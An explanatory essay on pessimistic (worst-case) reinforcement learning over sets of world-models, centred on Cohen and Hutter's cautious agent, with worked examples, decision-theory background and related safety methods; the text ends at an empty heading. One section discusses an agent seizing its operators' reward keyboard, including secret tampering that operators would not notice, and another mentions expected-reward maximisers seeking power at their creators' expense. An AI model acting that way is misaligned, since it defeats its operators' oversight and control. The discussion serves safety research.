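# Maximising worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models as a way to make reinforcement learning cautious

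## Reinforcement learning, world-models and the worst-case rule

An agent that is unsure how its surroundings work can keep several possible models of them, score each plan under each model, and choose the plan whose lowest score is highest. Decision theorists have studied this rule since the mid-twentieth century, under names such as maxmin and minimax, for choosing without trustworthy probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, some researchers have used it to make programs cautious. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built an idealised agent on the rule and proved that, if pessimistic enough, it probably never causes an event that has not happened before.

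### Actions, rewards and value

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A cleaning robot might turn left, receive a camera image, and get a reward of 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it isn't. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to pick an action or assign a probability to each action.

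Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. Cohen and Hutter drop that assumption. In their setting, an action on the first day can change what happens on the thousandth, and the agent may never see the same situation twice.

A world-model is a hypothesis about the environment: it gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far and the action taken. To compare policies under a world-model the agent needs a single number, and rewards arrive over time, so the usual device is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay. The value of a policy π under a world-model ν, after a history h, is

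V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at the present step, and E is the expectation when π supplies the actions and ν supplies the observations and rewards. Every reward is between 0 and 1, and the factor (1 − γ) keeps the value in the same range, because the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the present step contributes 0.1 to the value, and the same reward ten steps later contributes about 0.035.

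### Two ways to choose a policy

The agent does not know which world-model is true. A Bayesian treatment starts by giving each world-model a weight, its prior probability, with the weights adding up to 1. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. The agent multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability which that model gave to every observation and reward that actually arrived, and then rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

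w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂r₂ | h₁a₂) × …

where aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k, and h₁ is the record of the first step.

Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 under one world-model and 0.5 under another. The agent starts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, pulls the lever and gets nothing. Multiplying each weight by the probability its model gave to that result yields 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which rescale to about 0.32 and 0.68. The ratio of two models' weights changes only when they give different probabilities to what happens, so models that have given the same probabilities to the whole history keep their starting ratio, however long that history is.

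A Bayesian agent picks the policy with the highest value averaged over the world-models by posterior weight:

maximise over π: Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

The purest example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that nobody can compute exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as averaging over every computable environment, with exponentially more prior weight on simpler ones.

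The worst-case agent (the pessimistic agent, from here on) replaces the average with a minimum over a model set M:

maximise over π: the minimum, over ν in M, of V(π, ν, h)

In a small case from a proof in *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), the two objectives can lead to different choices. An agent can collect a modest reward c at every step or take an irreversible risky action. From then on, the risky action brings a reward of 1 per step under the good world-model and a loss of L per step under the bad one. With c = 0.5, L = 1, γ = 0.9 and a posterior weight of 0.9 on the good model, collecting c at every step has a value of 0.5 under both models. The risky action has a value of 0.9 under the good model and −0.9 under the bad one, which gives a posterior-weighted average of 0.72. (The negative reward falls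 outside the scale from 0 to 1, but shifting and rescaling all the rewards would change neither agent's choice.) The Bayesian agent therefore takes the risky action, while the pessimistic agent compares −0.9 with 0.5 and keeps collecting c.

If the good model is true, which has a posterior probability of 0.9, the pessimistic agent forgoes 0.4 of value. If the bad model is true, the Bayesian agent falls into a trap, a situation from which it can never recover the lost reward, and is 1.4 worse off than it needed to be. Weighted by the posterior, the Bayesian agent loses less on average, 0.14 against 0.36. The argument for the worst-case rule therefore has to rest on distrust of the posterior's weights or on a special dislike of traps.

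The model that gives the minimum depends on the policy, so a pessimistic agent doesn't simply believe the gloomiest model. Suppose a robot can take a bridge, take a tunnel or wait outside, and can't turn back from the bridge or the tunnel. The bridge has a value of 0.9 under model A and 0.2 under model B, the tunnel has 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B, and waiting has 0.5 under both. The three minimums are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the pessimistic agent waits. A Bayesian agent with these two models would never wait, because the bridge and the tunnel each average 0.55 at even odds, and one of them averages more at any other odds. Cohen and Hutter remark that the formula makes the agent look as though it believes an adversary sees its policy and then picks the environment.

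Randomising can help against such an adversary. A robot that takes the bridge with probability 5/12 and the tunnel otherwise has a value of 0.55 under both models, which is better than waiting. Cohen and Hutter let their agent choose only among deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't reduce the best achievable value under a single world-model, but it can reduce the best worst-case value over several, as it does here.

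### Three meanings of "worst case"

Work on cautious reinforcement learning uses "worst case" for at least two different things, and a third quantity often travels with them.

Of the three worst-case criteria, the oldest in reinforcement learning judges a policy by its worst possible outcome. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected value can be misleading and presented Q̂-learning, an algorithm that minimises the worst-case total discounted cost. García and Fernández (2015) reproduce Heger's example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but returns only 44 + 2γ on an unlucky run. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. Heger's criterion favours the second policy because its worst return is higher, although its expected return is one point lower.

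Stated for rewards, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) for each state s and action a, and after every step replaces it with the smaller of two numbers: the old estimate, and the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The estimate can only go down, so one unlucky outcome lowers it permanently, however rare that outcome is. García and Fernández report that when Chris Gaskett tried the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff with random transitions, its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger had also proposed a milder criterion that ignores returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

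The pessimistic agent maximises its worst *expected* reward over a set of models. In Heger's example the probabilities are known, so the set has only one model. The agent therefore maximises expected reward under that model and takes the first policy, the one with the occasional bad run. It guards against being wrong about the odds, but it accepts a gamble at known odds as readily as any other maximiser of expected reward. García and Fernández define separate criteria for the inherent randomness of the environment and for unknown parameters. They place research on robust Markov decision processes under the second criterion, because it takes the minimum over a set of possible transition probabilities.

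Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an average over the bad end of a distribution. Bongole and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Their CVaR is the mean regret in the worst 1 − α share of cases. The distribution can be over chance outcomes or over models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites earlier work that applies CVaR to randomness within a known process and, as a separate approach, earlier work that maximises expected value in the worst few per cent of models. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formally defines the version over models. The world-models are ranked by the expected reward a policy earns in each, and CVaR is the average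 of that reward over the models at or below the cut-off under which a share α of the agent's belief lies.

With a share of 100%, CVaR equals the Bayesian average, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the expected reward under the worst model with any weight. CVaR uses the posterior weights throughout, whereas Cohen and Hutter use them only to decide which world-models enter the set. Within the set, a model with a weight of 1% counts as much as one with 60%.

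### Ellsberg's urns

The rule comes from an old dispute about whether every uncertainty should be assigned a probability. Frank Knight argued in 1921 for separating risk, where probabilities are known or can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they are not. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, and the agent does not express it as a single probability distribution.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) give an everyday example in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*. They entered the same medical details for a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators, which gave estimates of the ten-year risk of heart disease ranging from 25% to 53%. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance could average the five estimates, but would have to choose how to weight them. They could instead keep the whole range and consider how each choice fares across it.

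Abraham Wald recommended minimax in 1950 for statistical problems in which a prior does not exist or the experimenter doesn't know it, and Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 taking the minimum over a set of priors. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave the example that made the issue hard to ignore. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in an undisclosed mix. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the draw to come from urn A.

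No single probability fits those preferences. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that the chance of black in B is under one half, and preferring red from A to red from B implies the same for red. The two chances would then add up to less than 1, but they must add up to exactly 1.

Now count the $100 as 1 and apply the worst-case rule. A ticket on urn A is worth 0.5, because only one mix is possible. A ticket on black from urn B is worth p if the share of black balls is p. If every mix is allowed, the minimum is at p = 0 and the ticket is worth 0. A ticket on red is worth 1 − p, and its minimum, at p = 1, is also 0. Urn A wins for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects thought it should. The criteria of the last few pages come apart neatly on this example, if for the two that need weights every share of black between 0 and 1 is equally likely:

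| What the agent computes | Ticket on black, urn A | Ticket on black, urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all mixes (Bayesian) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst outcome (Heger) | 0 | 0 |
| Worst expected payoff over all mixes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over the worst tenth of mixes (CVaR) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The figures for red are identical. The first two criteria are indifferent between the urns. Only the last two yield the common preference.

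However, a price of 0 is absurdly low. An agent that allows every mix would swap its $100 ticket on urn B for one cent. If it allowed only mixes with between 40 and 60 black balls, the ticket would be worth 0.4, which is far more sensible and still less than a ticket on urn A. This is also closer to Ellsberg's account, in which people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, but don't expect it. How cautious the rule is depends almost entirely on how wide the set is.

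### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

For a long time the rule sounded reasonable but lacked a foundation like that of expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) supplied one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1989. They considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world, and asked which preferences match the worst-case rule.

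Expected utility rests on an axiom called independence. If you prefer act f to act g, you should still prefer f after a coin toss has mixed each of them, in the same proportion, with any third act h. The problem with this axiom is that it rules out hedging, as the urns show. Suppose f is a ticket on black from urn B, g is a ticket on red from the same urn, and you like them equally. Independence then requires you to like them equally after each is mixed half and half with g. Mixing g with itself changes nothing, but mixing f with g gives a fair coin toss between black and red, which wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. You might prefer this mixture to g because it removes the uncertainty about the urn, but independence doesn't allow that preference.

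Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the axiom only for the case where h is constant, giving the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't hedge anything, so mixing it in should not reverse a preference. They called this weaker axiom certainty-independence and added another, uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two acts you like equally is at least as good as either. The remaining conditions are the ordinary ones that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

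They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, the preferences determine the set uniquely. Gilboa and Marinacci note that the set contains a single distribution exactly when the full independence axiom holds, so the Bayesian agent is a special case.

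In reinforcement learning, policies correspond to acts, discounted reward corresponds to utility, and the world-models in the set supply the distributions. The theorem requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a short list of models does not change any policy's worst-case value, because an average of values is never lower than the lowest of them. A bigger difference is that the theorem concerns a single choice, whereas a learning agent chooses again after every observation.

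The set in the theorem is derived from the person's preferences. Someone who allows every mix in urn B satisfies the axioms, and so does someone who allows only 40 to 60 black balls, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either set. Gilboa and Marinacci make a similar complaint about the Bayesian axioms, which may give a person reason to adopt some probability but don't establish which one makes sense. The theorem supports the worst-case rule, but it gives the designer of a cautious machine no help in choosing the models, on which the machine's behaviour depends.

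### Why designers want caution about the new

Economists used the rule mainly to describe and defend human choices. Its appeal for AI safety comes from the difficulty of specifying what a machine must not do. Some methods for safe reinforcement learning estimate the probability of reaching an error state and try to avoid such states. But García and Fernández point out that the learner has to visit error states repeatedly to learn that probability. A learner flying a helicopter would therefore have to crash it repeatedly. Random exploration has a related defect, since the learner must reach a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

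The problem is worse with a very capable agent, because it may fail in ways nobody has seen. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the argument that maximising expected reward would lead AIXI to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. The argument concerns an idealised agent, and Wyeth and Hutter qualify it with "arguably", but a designer who takes it seriously has to guard against such failures before seeing one.

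Cohen and Hutter start from the problem that, in a complicated enough environment, designers can't define the set of all bad outcomes and program the agent to avoid them. A weak agent in a simple world can instead watch a mentor, either a human or some trusted policy, and in each state take only actions that the mentor has already taken there. But in a complicated world the same state rarely recurs, and if the world is changing, an action that was safe yesterday may not be safe today. Cohen and Hutter therefore want an agent that is wary of any untried sequence of actions and tries one only when it has good grounds to think that what it has learned still applies.

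## What the agent does in a new situation, compared with a Bayesian agent

A pessimistic agent's caution comes from disagreement among its world-models, not from a built-in novelty detector. The models that keep a large posterior weight have mostly predicted the past well, so they tend to agree about actions the agent has often seen. When they all give an action the same value, the lowest value equals the average. But they need not agree about an untried action. Two models with identical track records can give it very different values, and then the lowest value may be far below the average.

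Suppose a delivery robot has driven the same road to a village all winter and has never crossed the frozen lake beside it. In model 1 the ice is thick and smooth, in model 2 it is thick but rough, and in model 3 it breaks.

| | Model 1 (posterior 0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) | Bayesian average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

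The Bayesian agent crosses the ice because its expected reward for crossing is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78, which is more than the 0.6 it expects from the road. The pessimistic agent, with all three models in its set, takes the road because the worst-case reward is 0 for the ice and 0.6 for the road. It would do the same if model 3 had a weight of 1%, provided the model was still in the set. The Bayesian agent would take the road only if model 3's weight rose above about 31%, with the other two keeping their 2:1 ratio.

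The pessimism level β determines whether the set includes model 3. It does at β = 0.95, but at 0.85 the set contains only models 1 and 2, so the pessimistic robot crosses too. Cohen and Hutter's rough guide is that the agent can be expected to act on a generalisation if the evidence supports it with more confidence than β. Here the evidence supports "the ice will hold" with 90% confidence, which is above 0.85 but below 0.95.

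The pessimistic robot does not avoid an action merely because it is new. If model 3 gave crossing the ice a value of 0.7, the robot would cross on the first day. The models may also disagree about a familiar action, such as taking the road after a storm. A model in which the road first collapses tomorrow fits all past observations perfectly, so only a low prior weight can keep it out of the set.

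Cohen and Hutter adapted the design from an optimistic agent that Peter Sunehag and Hutter described in 2015. That agent takes the maximum over its models instead of the minimum, so it would score the ice at 0.9 and go. The optimism was meant to encourage exploration, and Cohen and Hutter reversed it to discourage the agent from trying new things.

### The prior that would make a Bayesian agent do the same

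A Bayesian agent with a more pessimistic prior would also take the road. If it put a weight of 0.3 on model 3 and 0.7 on model 2, the ice's expected reward would be 0.56, below the road's 0.6. Any weight above 0.25 on model 3, with the rest on model 2, leads to the same choice, because at 0.25 the ice's expected reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, equal to the road's.

This is an instance of a general result from game theory. Imagine a game in which the agent picks a policy π while an opponent, usually called Nature, picks the weights w on the models, and neither sees the other's choice. The agent wants a high average value and Nature a low one. A least favourable prior is a choice of weights that makes the agent's best achievable average as low as possible. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which

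max over π, min over ν: V(π, ν) = min over w, max over π: Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

Suppose the best worst-case value and the best average value under a least favourable prior both equal 0.6. A policy that maximises the worst-case value then gets at least 0.6 under every model, so it averages at least 0.6 under that prior. No policy averages more than 0.6 under that prior, so the worst-case policy is Bayes-optimal for it.

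*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) shows that the equality holds for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon. The agent must also be free to randomise. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't meet this last condition, because it chooses among deterministic policies. In the last section's example, the pessimistic robot could take a bridge, take a tunnel or wait, and without randomising it chooses to wait. No prior makes waiting optimal, so no Bayesian agent would make that choice.

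Even when randomising is allowed, knowing the least favourable prior isn't enough to find the worst-case policy. At even odds, the bridge, the tunnel and every mixture of them have the same average reward, so a Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer the one mixture that protects it equally under both models. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that the worst-case policy in their problems had to mix several Bayes-optimal ones.

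It is also odd to call a least favourable prior a belief, because the weights that hurt the agent most depend on its available actions and their rewards. If the road gets slower, so that its value drops from 0.6 to 0.3 under every model, the pessimistic robot still takes it. To make the same choice, a Bayesian agent would now need a weight above 0.625 on model 3, again with the rest on model 2, even though nothing about the ice has changed. If the road is instead still worth 0.6 but the robot can also take a boat, worth 1 if the ice breaks and 0 if it holds, the pessimistic robot again takes the road. A Bayesian agent with a weight of 0.7 on model 3 would have taken the road before, but would now take the boat, which averages 0.7.

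The least favourable distribution in a set can depend on the loss function, and a general theorem in Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) shows how. For any loss function, they define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any available act achieves under it. Under regularity conditions, the least favourable distribution is the one with the highest entropy, and it has a Bayes-optimal act that also minimises the worst-case expected loss over the set. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, this entropy is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. When the loss is the squared error of a numerical guess, the entropy is the variance.

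The essay *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule* (MMEU stands for maximising minimum expected utility) objects that an agent following the rule acts as if certain that every ambiguity will resolve against it, however favourably earlier ones have resolved. In one example, a tennis match between Anabel and Zara is over and the agent doesn't know who won. It would refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice, because each player lost under one of its two models. The example counts against the deterministic version of the rule, but an agent that may toss a coin to choose the player has an even chance of winning under both models and should accept the bet.

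The complaint about Nature's kindness is also weaker against Cohen and Hutter's agent, because its set of world-models changes with the evidence. If the robot sees someone else drive safely across the lake, model 3 loses weight and may drop out of the set. But the robot won't collect that evidence itself. Even if it could back off the breaking ice after one unrewarded step, trying the lake would be worth only 0.54 under model 3 with a discount factor of 0.9, which is still less than taking the road.

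The essay's remedy is to put caution into the utilities, by giving ruin a very low utility if it is terrible and then maximising the average. This is good advice for a person choosing among bets with known prizes, but a designer who can't list the ruinous outcomes doesn't know which outcomes should get low utilities. Cohen and Hutter started from this problem.

### Minimising regret instead

Another cautious rule looks at regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true environment. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the road worth 0.6, this minimax-regret rule agrees with the pessimistic agent, since the road's worst regret is 0.3 and the ice's is 0.6. With the road worth only 0.3, the two rules part:

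| | Regret under model 1 | Under model 2 | Under model 3 | Worst regret | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ice | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks the ice, while the worst-case rule still picks the road. Minimax regret switches to the ice when the road's value falls below 0.45. At 0.45, the regret from missing the ice's best result equals the regret from losing the road.

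Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because worst-case value can give absurd results when Nature has too much freedom. If one allowed model gives no reward whatever the agent does, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, so worst-case value gives no basis for choosing between them. That model adds no regret to any policy, so it doesn't affect which policy minimises worst-case regret. In their tests on sets of 16 decision processes, the minimax-regret policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. On simulated slot machines with unknown odds, the least favourable prior for regret changed with the number of machines and the discount factor.

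Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used regret to choose training mazes. A simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well on average as one that looks for cheese, so training that maximises average reward, and stops a little short of the optimum, may produce either. A trainer that searches for mazes with high regret will put the cheese elsewhere, where running to the corner fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum has an expected regret of at most ε on whatever mix of mazes it later meets, provided the trainer could have chosen those mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training taught the wrong goal less often than training on randomly drawn mazes,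 though it didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

Maximising the worst-case value can still produce the wrong goal when some mazes offer little reward to any mouse. Suppose the cheese in one maze is almost out of reach. No mouse scores well there, and that low score sets the minimum even if the mouse does badly in easier mazes.

Still, this success doesn't carry over directly to the robot at the lake. The main theorem assumes that the mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy has no regret in any of them. The robot has to risk regret in some model because it can't see which one is true. A regret minimiser also counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so a single far-fetched model in which an untried action earns a huge reward can lead it to try that action. Adding an option that it doesn't take can also change its choice. With the road at 0.3, adding the boat again raises the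 ice's worst regret to 1, because the boat would have earned 1 if the ice broke. The road's worst regret rises to only 0.7 and the boat's is 0.9, so the agent goes back to the road. Under the worst-case rule, adding an option that the agent doesn't take never changes its choice, and the rule better suits a designer who mainly fears unprecedented events.

### Lava

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known illustration. Alice, an engineer, wants her robot Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function for the dirt and grass she expects, but Rob also meets lava. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

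Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares. Rob considers many possible sets of weights. He looks at the behaviour that Alice's function produces *in the training world* and gives more probability to weights under which that behaviour scores well. The training world has no lava, so the behaviour is equally good evidence for two sets of weights that differ only in whether they punish or reward lava. Rob correctly ends up unsure whether lava is good or bad.

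If Rob now maximises expected reward, its uncertainty about lava won't make it cautious. Say a square of lava is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability. The average is 0, so a short cut through the lava that saves one step is worth taking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average over reward functions is the same as planning with the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stressed the same point in a comment on Cohen and Hutter, saying that the robot avoids lava because of risk-averse planning, and that the inference only makes it unsure about lava.

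The researchers drew a sample of weights from Rob's posterior and had him choose the path with the highest reward under the worst weights in the sample. When those weights give −10 a square, he goes around those squares. The researchers tried choosing the worst weights once for the whole path and choosing them separately at each step. Choosing them at each step was much more robust, probably because a single sampled set of weights then didn't have to be bad for every type of terrain at once.

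Rewards have no natural zero, and when a robot maximises the worst case over reward functions, its choice can depend on where the zero is set. Averaging avoids this problem. If two actions are described so that all the features of the second are 0, the second is worth 0 under every set of weights, and the robot will choose it unless the first is better under *every* set. If the first action's features are all 0 instead, the first becomes the safe choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to fix a reference point, and the one that worked best in their tests was the average features seen in training. Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem because their models predict the rewards the agent actually receives, on a scale with a fixed 0.

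In the main experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when no feature identified lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as target. The experiment compared robots that followed the written reward with robots that used both the inference and worst-case planning, so the argument about averages, more than the experiment, shows that the worst-case step is necessary.

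Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this planning has an obvious drawback, since Rob would also avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward, which still uses the posterior weights. For the robot at the lake, the variance of the ice's value is about 0.07, so the robot would choose the 0.6 road only if the multiple exceeded about 2.6.

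### An agent tempted to seize its reward

The same reasoning may apply to a far more serious kind of new situation. Suppose an operator types in a capable agent's rewards at a keyboard. Cohen and Hutter consider two models such an agent might form, one in which the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard and one in which it is how satisfied the operators are. While the operators honestly enter how satisfied they are, both models predict the same rewards, so the agent can't tell from the evidence which is correct.

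The two models predict different rewards if the agent takes over the keyboard. Suppose the takeover has a value of 1 under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model, and ordinary work has a value of 0.7 under both (the numbers are illustrative). A Bayesian agent will seize the keyboard if it gives the keyboard model a weight above two thirds. Cohen and Hutter add that a Bayesian agent would gain from experimenting even when unsure, because it could change its strategy once it knew which model was right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set gives the takeover a value of at most 0.1 and keeps working.

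In the 2020 post that introduced his and Hutter's agent, Cohen guessed that a much lower β would be enough for this than for their formal guarantee that the agent won't, say, kill everyone. The satisfaction model is a natural hypothesis that may well have a large weight, whereas the guarantee depends on more contrived hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and say they haven't settled the matter. It has at least one gap, because operators who don't notice a small act of tampering remain satisfied. The satisfaction model may therefore value secret tampering at 0.7, the same as honest work, and taking the minimum then gives the agent no reason either to tamper or to refrain. The argument is much stronger in the case of an open takeover, which the operators would almost certainly notice.

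### When the familiar course is the disaster

Now suppose a landslide has started above the robot's road. Staying on the road is worth 0.05 in all three models, and taking the ice is still worth 0.9, 0.8 or 0. The Bayesian agent takes the ice because its average value is 0.78. A regret minimiser does too, since it can lose at most 0.05 by leaving the road. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0.05 and 0, and stays under the landslide. As *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule* argues, inaction is also a choice. Here it is a terrible one, because the agent accepts 0.05 to avoid a 10% chance of an outcome that is barely worse.

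Cohen and Hutter's main protection is the mentor, who can act on the agent's behalf. At each step the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It asks for help if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would cross the ice, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. The robot draws model 1 with probability 0.6, and then asks if the margin is below 0.85, which has probability 0.425. It draws model 2 with probability 0.3, and then asks if the margin is below 0.75, which has probability 0.375. The overall probability that it asks is about 37% at each step, and about 90% within five steps if nothing else changes.

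A landslide doesn't always allow five steps. A robot that expects its mentor to stay on the road will see nothing to gain from asking, so it won't ask. But if even the best policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent always asks. The robot is therefore certain to ask for help if the road is worth 0, but may not if it is worth 0.05.

In its favour, the passive agent also often leaves people no worse off than if they had never built it. But this is true only while they keep some other way to respond, and it becomes a weaker defence as they leave more of the response to the agent.

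The designer could lower β until model 3 leaves the set. The robot would then escape over the ice, but it would also cross on an ordinary day for a modest gain, with the same 10% risk of falling through. Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Shah doubted that any method of this kind, which leaves human values unspecified, could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

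## Which world-models the set must contain

The robot at the lake takes the road or the ice depending on whether its model set includes the model in which the ice breaks. In Cohen and Hutter's design, nobody picks the members by hand. The agent has a list of world-models, possibly an infinite one, and at every timestep it builds the set afresh:

1. It updates the posterior weight of each model on the list.
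2. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest, breaking ties arbitrarily.
3. It adds models to the set from the top and stops as soon as their total weight exceeds β.
4. It finds the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest, and takes that policy's next action unless it asks the mentor.

The robot's three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the road is worth 0.6 under all of them.

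| β | Models kept | Total weight | Worst case for the ice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Ice |
| 0.85 | 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Ice |
| 0.95 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | Road |

The kept models' total probability must be strictly greater than β, so at β = 0.9 the robot would keep all three. As β falls towards 0, the robot keeps only the most probable model and values the ice at 0.9, whereas a Bayesian agent would value it at the average, 0.78.

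A model with a weight of at least 1 − β is always in the set, because the set's total weight must exceed β and the other models together weigh at most β. Whether a lighter model is included depends on how the rest of the weight is spread. With ten equally probable models and β = 0.85, the agent keeps nine and drops one by the arbitrary tie-break, even if the dropped model is the only one in which the ice breaks.

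The set of models changes as the robot gathers evidence. Suppose β is 0.95 and the robot sees a loaded sledge cross the lake, an event with probability 0.9 under models 1 and 2 and 0.2 under model 3. The weights become about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. The first two now sum to more than 0.95, so model 3 drops out and the robot will cross. If the robot then hears a loud crack, which has probability 0.1 under models 1 and 2 and 0.6 under model 3, model 3's weight rises to about 0.13 and the model rejoins the set. A model is excluded permanently only if it gave zero probability to something the robot observed.

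The agent can find the set even when the list of models is infinite. The weights add up to 1, so a finite number of models is always enough to exceed β. The agent checks models in descending order of prior weight. A model's posterior weight, before rescaling, is its prior weight multiplied by a series of probabilities, so it can't exceed the prior weight. This means no unchecked model can have a posterior weight, before rescaling, above the prior weight of the last model checked. The agent can stop once the models above that limit have enough total weight.

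If this procedure is to produce an agent that is both careful and useful, the set has to meet four conditions.

### The truth, or something below it

If the set contains the true environment, the policy's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value, because the minimum over the set can't be higher than the value in the true environment. This guarantee can fail badly when the true environment is missing from the set. For example, a robot with β = 0.85 expects at least 0.8 from crossing the ice, but gets 0 if the ice really does break.

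Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model is on the full list and has a positive prior weight. Their proofs don't apply if it isn't on the list. They prove that its posterior weight almost surely stays bounded away from 0, but whether it is in the set at a given moment still depends on β.

The guarantee can hold even if the set does not contain the true world-model, though. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) studies agents that must compute a policy from a fixed log of past transitions, and seeks a lower bound on the policy's true return that holds with high probability. For this, it is enough that some model in the set gives the chosen policy a value no higher than its true return.

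In one of Petrik and Russell's examples, an action leads to three states with true probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the states are worth 0, 0 and 1, the action is worth 0.5. A set that contains only the false probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4 values it at 0.4, which is a safe underestimate. But if the states are worth 2, 1 and 0, the action is worth 0.8 and the same set gives 1.2, an overestimate. A false model that is safe for one policy can therefore be unsafe for another. Petrik and Russell's algorithm computes a policy, checks whether the set is safe for that policy's values, and if it isn't, enlarges the set and tries again. It may never finish, in which case it can fall back on an ordinary, wider set.

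### A disaster for every new event

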